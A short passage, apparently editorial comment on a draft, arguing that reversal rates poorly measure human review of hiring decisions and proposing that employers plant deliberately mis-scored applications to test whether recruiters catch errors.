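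The draft treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. That is a poor measure on its own, because an employer could reverse a few decisions for show, and a reviewer who confirms a correct decision may have been just as thorough.

A better test of human review is to plant mistakes. Airports do this by showing security staff fake images of weapons among the real bags. An employer could mix 20 invented applications with deliberately wrong scores into a month's work and count how many of those scores its recruiters correct. If they correct only two, the employer shouldn't claim that a person checks every decision.
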